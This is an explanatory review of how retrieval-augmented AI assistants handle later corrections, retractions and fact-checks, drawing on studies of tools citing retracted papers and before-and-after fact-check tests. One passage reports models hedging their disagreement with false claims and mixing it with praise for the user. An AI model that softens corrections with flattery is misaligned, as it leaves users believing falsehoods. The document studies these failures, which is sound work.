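# Do retrieval-augmented language models surface later corrections or stay anchored on the original claim?

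## What counts as a correction, and where can an assistant lose it?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Training gives it parametric memory, which is whatever it can state without looking anything up. That memory reflects the world as it stood when the training data ended, mistakes included. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and software adds them to the model's input before it answers. Chat assistants with web search work this way, and so do many tools that answer questions from a company's own files.

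Old pages stay online after someone updates, corrects, retracts or disputes their contents, so one search can return an original claim, a later statement that undercuts it, or both. Which of the two reaches the user depends partly on the kind of later statement, since a changed population figure and a fraudulent trial call for different answers. It also depends on a series of mechanical steps, any of which can drop the later statement.

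### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks whether some supplement lowers blood pressure. The assistant turns the question into a query, which it sends to the search system. There, a retriever compares the query with an index, a catalogue of documents prepared for searching, and selects perhaps a hundred candidates. Some retrievers match words. Others convert the query and every document into long lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so a page about "hypertension" can match a question about blood pressure. Both kinds must search a huge collection in a fraction of a second, so their choices are rough. A reranker then scores the candidates more carefully and reorders them.

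Software copies the top few results into the model's context, which is all the text the model has as input when it answers. It sometimes copies whole pages, but often only a passage or the snippet that a search engine shows under a link. The model then writes the answer and attaches citations. A cited page may not support the sentence that cites it, or may have since been corrected or retracted.

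Agentic search repeats this loop. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. The model starts from a question $q$ with a time constraint, such as "the latest". In round $i$ it issues a query $s_i$, and the retriever $R$ returns documents $D_i = R(s_i)$. The model reasons over everything gathered so far, then searches again unless it judges the evidence sufficient or its budget has run out. After $T$ rounds it answers from the union $D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_T$. A later query may therefore find a correction that the first one missed, but unless the software trims the context, an outdated page from round one is still there when the model answers.

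### Four kinds of later statement

An **update** differs from the original claim because the world changed. Hu and colleagues use the example of the record for most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys, which Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared with four each before February 2024. A 2023 page reporting that tie was right at the time. A good answer gives the new value unless the user asked about 2023.

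A **correction** states that the original claim was wrong when its author made it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Corrections and Version Control*, reserves corrections for errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. Outside journals, fact-checks also correct such errors. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police had arrested 183 arsonists during the Australian bushfires. The posts were false from the start, since according to the police, 183 people faced legal action and only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. A good answer withdraws the claim, gives the right figure, and points out if the user's question assumed the false one.

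A **retraction** is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that had suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. A good answer stops using the paper as support and tells the user about the retraction. Whether it should also call the finding false depends on why the paper was retracted. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists fabricated data, plagiarism, duplicate publication and unverifiable authorship among the grounds. A plagiarised paper can report a true result, so the assistant may only need another source for the same conclusion. Journals can also retract a paper with an honest error and republish a corrected version, which an assistant should cite instead.

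A **rebuttal** argues against the original claim without settling the matter. For example, a second team might reanalyse a trial's data and write to the journal that the benefit disappears when two patients are excluded, and the first team might reply that those patients should be included. ICMJE explicitly does not classify such debates, or evolving science, as errors. A good answer reports the dispute. It also reports any expression of concern, which is an editor's notice of possible problems that may lead to a retraction.

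Preferring the newest page is a decent rule for updates but a bad one for rebuttals, since the latest letter to the editor may be mistaken. Hu and colleagues examined two existing benchmarks of old and new documents and found that nearly all the misleading documents predated the right one, so choosing the newest was enough. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence of how well a model handles updates, but it is little evidence of how well it handles claims that were wrong from the start.

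### Five stages at which a correction can drop out

An assistant can lose a correction at the indexing stage if the search system doesn't hold the correction or doesn't link it to the original. ICMJE asks journals to publish a notice that cites the original article, list it in a table of contents so that databases index it, and mark earlier electronic versions as superseded. Some publishers instead change articles without publishing a notice, which leaves the search system nothing to find. For retractions, NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from a US standards body, lists several ways publishers break the link: they give the notice and the retracted paper the same DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), delete the paper's database record instead of updating it, or display its status differently across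 platforms. The recommendations don't cover ordinary errata, so smaller corrections are even less standardised.

**Retrieval.** Hu and colleagues distinguish two failures. The model may write a flawed query, such as one with the wrong year, or outdated pages may outrank newer ones even when the query is fine. Corrections are also harder to retrieve because a user who believes the original claim tends to use its wording, which best matches the original page and those that repeat it. Ranking formulas can add to this disadvantage.

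An assistant can lose a correction at the reading stage, when the search returns it but it never enters the context. The assistant may work from snippets without opening the page, or the software may cut off a long article before the editor's note at the bottom.

**Preference.** When the context contains both statements, the model has to choose the correct one. Hu and colleagues test for this by running the model again with only the correct evidence. If it still fails, they record an interpretation error, such as a misread table. If it succeeds but fails when the other documents are restored, they record distraction.

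Finally, an assistant can lose a correction when reporting it, if the answer doesn't make it noticeable to a person. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) offers only indirect evidence of how hard this is, because its models did no searching and its claims were false from the start. Seven models responded to students and professors who wanted study resources or papers related to a false statement. Responses averaged about 47 lines, with the disagreement in two or three of them, and the models often hedged it or mixed it with praise. In an accompanying experiment, 300 crowdworkers rated false statements before and after seeing such responses. Among English speakers, 28.7% of the later ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate when the disagreement was only indirect, compared with 46.7% when the refutation was explicit. Results were similar for German speakers, but Chinese speakers did not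 show the same advantage for explicit refutation, so the best wording may depend on the audience.

Losses at these stages compound. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each applies only to the corrections that got through the previous stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | Invented rate | Corrections left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The index holds the correction and its link to the original | 0.90 | 90 |
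| Retrieval | The search returns it | 0.70 | 63 |
| Reading | Its text enters the context | 0.90 | 57 |
| Preference | The model sides with it | 0.85 | 48 |
| Reporting | The answer conveys it clearly | 0.80 | 39 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, is about 0.39, so about 61 users in 100 never get the correction, even though no single rate looks terrible. Fixing one stage has a limited effect. Perfect reporting would raise the total to 48%, and perfect retrieval, the weakest stage here, would raise it to 55%. A second search with an independent 70% chance of success would raise retrieval to 91% and the total to 50%. In practice, second searches are rarely independent, because a model that starts from a wrong premise tends to carry it into the next query.

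The same arithmetic explains why laboratory results can look much better than results in everyday use. An experimenter who gives the model both documents in full skips the first three stages. This imaginary system would score 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, on such a test, but 39% in everyday use.

### What "anchored" can mean

An assistant can stay anchored on the original claim in several ways. The simplest is to repeat the claim as though nobody had corrected it. It may also cite the original source without a warning, even in a sentence that is otherwise careful. Human authors often do this too. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) reports that roughly 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. A retriever that searches the scholarly literature will therefore find many pages that present a retracted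 paper as sound.

The subtlest failure is acknowledging a correction but still reasoning from the old claim. For example, an assistant might mention that a trial has been withdrawn, then recommend the dose that only that trial supported. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, describes a related problem in which developers treat an update as a local edit, so summaries and plans derived from the old value can remain alongside the corrected fact. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that truthful retraining restored a fact but not the decisions built on it.

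Terminology is not settled, so comparing studies by their labels is risky. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud software, uses "anchoring" to mean a failure to explore alternatives. It has a separate category for a model that keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it.

### The continued influence effect

Psychologists have long known that people can keep reasoning from a claim after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read about a warehouse fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment with a French translation of the original text and describe it in detail in *I know It's false*. Participants read 15 short messages in order. In one version, message 6 reports cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a closet, which suggests a careless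 owner and a cause for the explosions. In message 13, a police investigator says the closet was empty. The control group learns in message 6 that the closet was empty, and its message 13 is about two firefighters leaving hospital. All participants then answer questions that test recall of the story and questions that ask for inferences, such as where the explosions probably happened.

In the 1994 experiment, the two groups recalled the story about equally well, but those who had read about the paint and gas used them far more in their explanations, a very large difference of 1.521 standard deviations. In a replication, Laurent and colleagues had 44 participants divide ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions. Recall was again nearly equal, but people who had seen the false report gave an average of 21.7 points to answers that relied on it, compared with 15.8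 in the control group. The difference was 0.688 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 1.294. The effect therefore replicated at less than half its original size, and its true size remains very uncertain.

Johnson and Seifert corrected some readers immediately, before they could draw many conclusions from the false report. Those readers made just as many inferences from the misinformation as readers who got the correction late, which suggests that the problem isn't simply a failure to track down and revise earlier conclusions. Giving readers another cause for the fire did help, since it replaced the explanation they lost on learning that the closet was empty. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that telling people about the effect in advance also weakened it.

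Whether a correction appears to have worked can depend on the choice of control group. In *Comparing the Use of Open and Closed Questions for Web-based Measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) showed their control group the denial, which mentioned paint cans and gas cylinders, without showing them the earlier false report. That group mentioned the paint and gas as often as the misinformed group did. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence from merely mentioning the items. Laurent and colleagues object that it could equally mean the correction had worked. This is awkward for an assistant because a correction usually has to name the claim it corrects.

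Language models' output can resemble the continued influence effect, but there may be other explanations. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. Compared with a baseline of divided peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers raised the rate at which models repaired a wrong answer only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues note the resemblance to Johnson and Seifert's work, where a correction without an explanation did little. They also suggest that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, which may explain the difference.

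*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) offers a closer parallel. Ding gave models pairs of sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured which day they expected next. In the control text, Thursday was the day of a dinner, so the models had seen the word equally often. In eight of nine models, the original statement still pulled predictions towards Thursday, multiplying the odds of Thursday over Monday by between 1.8 and 10. A model can show this shift in probability and still answer "Monday".

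Both sentences are in the context word for word, so forgetting can't be the cause. These models compute an internal representation of each word as it arrives and do not revise it afterwards, so a later correction can't change how the original statement is represented. Ding then blocked particular connections inside the models to see how the old value reached the answer. In six models, the old value travelled through the words after the original statement, including the correction. In the other three, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the answer drew directly on the original statement, at least in part.

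## Do assistants tell users that a paper has been retracted?

Retractions are probably the easiest corrections to test. A journal issues a dated public notice about one identifiable paper, so a researcher can check whether an answer mentions the retraction without settling who is right about the science. The wording of the question matters, because someone who asks "Has this paper been retracted?" already suspects something, while most people ask about a topic and need the assistant to warn them unprompted.

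### Nine free tools and fifteen retracted papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of ready-made assistants. It tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Six of the tools were general-purpose, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were aimed at researchers. The papers came from Retraction Watch, a news site that also keeps a database of retractions. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on its list, including the Wakefield paper on MMR and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The other five were the most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

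For each paper, the team opened a new chat and asked five questions. They asked for an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, then for relevant articles on those keywords, then for a summary of the paper, identified by its title and authors. Finally, they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why. The team asked everything twice, and two researchers marked the answers right or wrong. They marked an answer wrong if it used the retracted paper without an explicit warning.

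| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Questions whose mark changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
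| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The middle column, which matters most to an unsuspecting user, totals 43 failures in 135 pairings of tool and paper, or 32%. This figure probably makes the tools look better than they are, because an overview that leaves out the retracted paper counts as correct. Labenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the tool had filtered the paper, never had it, or simply selected others. Copilot's low count may mean that it screens well or just that it names few papers. The team later added a control group of sound papers, which the tools found in up to 90% of cases, but this test used newer versions of the tools.

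Assistants still made errors when users asked about a retracted paper directly. Copilot included only two papers in its overviews without a warning, but it failed at least one question on 11. So for at least nine papers, it went wrong only after the user had named the paper, when asked to summarise it, confirm the retraction or give the reason. The same was true of at least nine papers each for ScienceOS and Consensus, and at least four for ChatGPT 5. The study's design may have contributed to this, because all five questions shared a chat. An assistant that had just summarised a paper as sound still had that summary in its context when the user asked about the retraction.

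An answer got no credit if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. That seems fair, since readers can easily miss an indirect disagreement. Requiring five right answers in a row is harsher. A tool with an independent 88% chance on each question would get all five right only 53% of the time, which is the rate ChatGPT 5 achieved. One of the papers, a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, is also an awkward test case. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 and republished a corrected analysis with much the same conclusion, so an overview that reports the finding without a warning doesn't mislead readers much.

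Fifteen papers is a small sample. A standard 95% interval runs from about 30% to 75% for ChatGPT 5's score and from 11% to 52% for Copilot's, so the ranking of the general-purpose tools means little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between them and the research tools, since the general-purpose tools got full marks in 36 of 90 attempts and the research tools in none of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several research tools rely on static databases that rarely synchronise with retraction records, but could not check this. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical, and paid versions of the tools may do better.

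### What models can recall without searching

Some of these failures could come from poor search and others from the model itself. One way to separate them is to test models without search, as Thelwall (2026) did in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* with three open-weight models: GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each model was given the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had drawn heavy media and social media attention, and had to answer whether each paper had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data included news of the retractions.

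GPT-OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 25 and DeepSeek 19. The models answered "not retracted" for the other 82 to 88%. They tended to recognise the same papers. All three got 14 right, compared with about 0.5 expected if their answers were independent, and all three missed 125. Apparently, a few retractions are famous enough to be stored in the models' parametric memory, but most of the others are not. In many of the wrong answers, the models explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, treating a missing label as evidence that the paper had not been retracted.

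Assistants often gave bad reasons even when they answered correctly. Gemma correctly labelled a well-known superconductivity paper as retracted, but attributed the retraction to concerns about reproducibility and data fabrication. The notice in *Nature* concerns the provenance of the materials, how the team made and processed its measurements, and the reliability of the electrical resistance data. Gemma added the accusation of fabrication, which is a serious one.

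Thelwall also ran 34,070 sound papers from eight journals through the same models, which rarely claimed that any had been retracted. With the full text in the context, the models together made 55 false claims of retraction, about 0.1% of the usable answers, although nearly half of the responses contained no usable answer. With only titles and abstracts, they made 28. One false claim included a complete retraction notice, which named the wrong journal and listed the works that the paper had supposedly copied.

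A "yes" from an offline model is worth following up, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted. The models answered "no" for almost all the sound papers but also for 82 to 88% of the retracted ones, so a "no" lowers the odds of a retraction by only 12 to 18%. It presumably lowers them even less for obscure papers.

These models also can't tell which papers have been retracted by reading them critically, because they report clear errors in most papers. When Thelwall asked them whether full papers contained clear errors of method, Gemma said yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal. Across all the models, the lowest rate was 58%, for a humanities journal.

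Models recognise a retraction much more often when the text labels it. Three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title, had been included by accident in the set of sound papers. When given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. This is a small sample, but 89% is far higher than 12 to 18%.

An earlier experiment tested what happens when the user never mentions retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 high-profile papers. Journals had retracted most of them, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The team asked the model to score each paper's research quality 30 times, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports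 mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale where four stars means world-leading, 73% of the papers averaged between three and four stars. The team also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Those low scores are consistent with the model responding to a retraction when it is in the context, though the notices may have scored badly just because they aren't research.

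The same team then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers that journals had withdrawn only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini whether each claim was true, ten times per claim. About 66% of the answers were positive, ranging from "true" to "partially supported", and 1.1% were that the claim was false. Not all of the positive answers were wrong, since a retracted claim can still be true, but some were. For example, one claim about the earliest known species of cheetah rested on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

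For five claims, all ten answers expressed doubt. Three of those claims were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained a great deal of text about these disputes, or that OpenAI may have added safeguards for major health topics. Neither would help the model flag a little-publicized retraction in a field like materials science.

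Training data may explain much of why assistants don't know about retractions. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models, and found about 12,200. In a checked sample of 145, the collection contained no mention of the retraction for 79%, so a model trained on this text would get those papers' findings without the retraction notices. Gracia co-founded a company that sells tools in this area, and an AI model did the readings, but the count relies mostly on matching titles and years. A bigger uncertainty is how closely peS2o resembles the undisclosed data behind commercial models, which also train on news and web pages where people discuss retractions.

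### What changes when the assistant can search

Search ought to help, since the notice is often a click away. The results are better than the offline ones, but patchy.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote one question for each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and put it to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3. Each question took the form "Which study concludes that ...?", followed by the paper's conclusion, so it came close to identifying the paper. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 46 of them (about 62%). Grok used retracted papers in 69 answers and flagged 32 (about 46%), although the study's text and table disagree slightly on these counts. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. The study's methods section does not mention search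 settings, but so many invented references suggest that DeepSeek was answering from memory. None of the three models labelled any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

Some of the same researchers had earlier asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study as finding unacknowledged retracted papers in over 70% of prompts. That is hard to reconcile with five cases out of 21, so this result deserves little weight until someone explains the difference.

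The magazine ran a more useful test in June 2025, when its reporters put questions based on the same 21 papers to four tools marketed for research. Elicit referenced five of the retracted papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and no answer mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the reporters repeated the test in August, it cited only five of the papers. The drop suggests that Consensus's main problem had been a lack of retraction data. Some of the drop could be noise, because the Graz team found that a quarter of Consensus's marks changed when they asked the same question again.

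Chatbots are bad at spotting retracted papers in a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with one of the longest retraction records in science, 50 were papers of his that still stand, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers, probably because they were partly going by the name. Both figures are far above the 0.1% that Thelwall found for ordinary papers. When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some replies were vaguer, with phrases such as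 "worth double-checking".

Assistants seem much more likely to report a retraction when other people have written about it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, informally compares how assistants handled two retracted papers from 2020. One was a *Nature Communications* article on mentorship in science, whose retraction drew commentary in journals and on blogs. The other was retracted in 2021 after a reader spotted an analytical error, and its retraction drew almost no comment. Ai2 ScholarQA explained the first retraction but missed the second. Tay suspects that it had picked up the first from later articles that discussed it. OpenAI's and Gemini's "deep research" modes, which search the open web at length, caught both, finding the second through a single Retraction Watch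 post.

Undermind, another academic search tool, instead missed the famous retraction and caught the little-publicized one, apparently because only that paper's record had "RETRACTED" in its title. Two papers are too few to establish a rule, but this result agrees with what happened to the three labelled papers in Thelwall's offline test.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and assistants have improved a great deal since. The evidence on current products is almost entirely anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT called a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink the most directly relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, although the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article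 on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal look for such failures, and they don't report how many other questions they tried, which model version they used, or whether it searched. Their two examples show that an assistant can still recommend retracted papers when the user asks for trustworthy work, but not how often this happens.

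### How the warning gets separated from the paper

In most of these cases the retraction was on record somewhere but wasn't included with the paper's text. One reason is that publishers commonly issue the notice as a separate document. A typical example is *Retracted* (2023), Hindawi's notice for a paper on a neural network that detects cancer in CT images. It has its own DOI and reports systematic manipulation of the publication and peer-review process. Apart from the title, it contains nothing about the network or how well it worked. A search for CT cancer detection may therefore rank it low, and even when the notice is in a model's context, it doesn't establish whether the finding is true.

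That last problem is common. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for only 27%. They cited paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, and plagiarism for 11%.

Software also has to match the retraction notice to the right paper, which is fiddly. When Thelwall and colleagues merged two lists of retractions, they found that the same article could appear under two DOIs because the journal had published the notice separately, or under two titles because one database had garbled a Greek letter or used a different hyphen. Their merged list of 56,705 DOIs still contained duplicates after cleaning.

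Authors also post their papers on preprint servers, in repositories and on personal websites, and a retraction notice on the publisher's page doesn't change those copies. Tay uploaded two PDF versions of the quietly retracted paper to several assistants and asked for a summary. In one version, the only sign of the retraction was a small "Check for updates" button. The other had "RETRACTED" printed in bold across the page. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM summarised both without a warning. According to Tay, assistants often don't mention such a stamp unless the user asks about retraction. If they do mention it when asked, then they were able to read the stamp but left it out of the summary.

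Tay found that two search tools, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant, could summarise a retracted paper with no warning in the answer, even when their own records correctly flagged the retraction. The retraction badge was in the search interface, while the model's text came from a different source.

Caitlin Bakker, a specialist in research tools at the University of Regina, told MIT Technology Review that publishers also mark retractions in very different ways and use labels such as "correction" and "expression of concern" for many different reasons. If more publishers followed the NISO recommendations, tools could identify retractions more reliably. But that wouldn't update copies on personal websites or require assistants to repeat what the record contains.

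The most practical source for tool builders is the Retraction Watch database, which anyone can download free from Crossref, the organization that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling the database comprehensive because people have to enter and check everything by hand. It also misses "stealth" retractions, which publishers never announce, according to *Predicting retracted research*, a study that used the database to train retraction classifiers. Gracia drew 400 retractions at random from the database and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that some of these tools use. OpenAlex had 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. This comparison can't detect retractions that both sources miss, but it does mean that a tool could catch most known retractions with an automatic look-up. In *Dead Science Walking*,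 Chauhan (2026) also recommends that developers score AI research systems on their awareness of retractions.

### How often human authors mention a retraction

People often fail to mention retractions too. Bakker reports that roughly 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, while ChatGPT-4o flagged the retracted stem-cell papers it used in 62% of its answers. The comparison is unfair to human authors, because the stem-cell questions pointed directly to the retracted paper, whereas an author may cite from a PDF saved years before the retraction. Still, an assistant that flagged half of the retracted papers it cited would acknowledge retractions more often than the literature it searches does.

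Of the 397 retracted papers from Gracia's sample in OpenAlex, 212 had at least one late citation, meaning one from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median across the sample was one late citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. An attempt to measure how the citing works used the retracted papers failed its own accuracy check. Among the 24 late citations that a second reading confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

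Removing a retracted paper from an assistant's index does not remove later reviews that repeat its result. Papers that cite a retracted paper can also alert an assistant to the retraction. Ai2 ScholarQA apparently learned of one retraction from articles that discussed it, but few citing papers mention that the work was retracted.

Citing authors sometimes also miss a sound replacement for a retracted paper. *Post retraction citations in context* follows a 2007 paper on biomarkers of oxidative stress, which the journal *Toxicology* retracted within ten months because it copied whole sentences from an earlier article. It went on to receive over a hundred citations. The study examined 11 citing papers from 2015 and 2016, and all of them cited the retracted paper approvingly. The earlier article was still available and sound, but none of the recent papers that cited the copy cited the original.

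## Do published fact-checks and news updates change what assistants say?

Retraction notices usually concern papers that have been public for months or years, while a false news story may circulate for only days before anyone checks it. The fact-check then appears on a different website. Researchers can therefore question an assistant just before and just after a correction appears.

### Before and after a fact-check

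Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing whether its fact-checks change what AI assistants say in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, then asked again after publication. Most of the claims were wrong from the start, and many concerned pictures or videos, such as a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

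In five months Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. It doesn't say how many claims or answers it checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Some entries cover several models, and counting each model separately gives about 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after, one of them new. That would be a drop of almost 90% if Full Fact repeated every question and listed every remaining error, but it doesn't say whether it did.

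The individual cases are mixed. All three models that had called the Ryanair image real corrected themselves. After Full Fact debunked an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had misattributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

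Something other than the fact-check may explain why an answer improves after publication. Other outlets may have debunked the same claim, or the company may have updated its model. The answer may also have changed by chance, and because the comparison starts from answers that were wrong the first time, chance changes will tend to look like improvements.

An earlier study makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect for one of the same models. On a single day in April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked disinformation to four chatbots, using eight separate sessions of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and two of its answers to the same prompt disagreed 17% of the time on average. In half of those disagreements, the wrong answer comes first. The chance that a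 wrong answer turns into an acceptable one on a second try is therefore

$$\frac{0.17/2}{0.135} \approx 0.63.$$

About 63% of Gemini's wrong answers would have gone away if someone had asked again, with no new fact-check. This figure is rough because it rests on about 14 wrong answers to different questions. Even so, researchers running a before-and-after test should ask each question several times on both occasions. They should also include similar claims that nobody fact-checked in between, to measure how much answers improve anyway.

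Full Fact's best evidence is that the corrected answers often cited its articles, which chance improvement on a second try wouldn't explain. Fact-checks evidently can reach an assistant within days, but how often they do is unknown.

OpenAI criticised the test because Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The links may well have affected the answers. When asked about a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus. These answers look like guesses about a picture the models couldn't see. Google objected that the Gemini models tested were out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, so it is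 weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered before the fact-checks appeared.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Chatbots did rather well in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by the US broadcaster NPR in August 2026. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

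On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To get credit, an answer had to challenge the story at the beginning, analyse its premise or sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers who supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

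NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines left a story unchallenged. A page of search results failed only if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even though a reader would still have to find it. Chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, while Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

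NPR's test can't detect excessive suspicion, because all 15 stories were false and a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did show such suspicion in Full Fact's exercise, where it dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and did so again after the fact-check came out.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

In other tests, the share of answers supporting false claims ranges from a few percent to more than a third. Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim. NewsGuard had earlier reported 33% for stories from the same network of Kremlin-linked websites, known as Pravda. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten other false claims.

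Part of the gap comes from how failure is defined. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, an audit of four models on 63 fabricated stories, found that the models rejected the story in 81% of 2,268 answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% left it unclear whether the story was true, so the failure rate is 3% or 19%, depending on whether unclear answers count. Failure rates also depend on how often models decline to answer. According to NewsGuard, chatbots in its 2025 audit answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time, whereas a year earlier they had often declined to answer.

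Timing also affects the results. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before it had published its correction, when the original post might have been almost the only relevant page. NPR asked about some stories that were months old. The two tests therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, especially since Full Fact published a list of errors, while NPR published an average that includes the successes.

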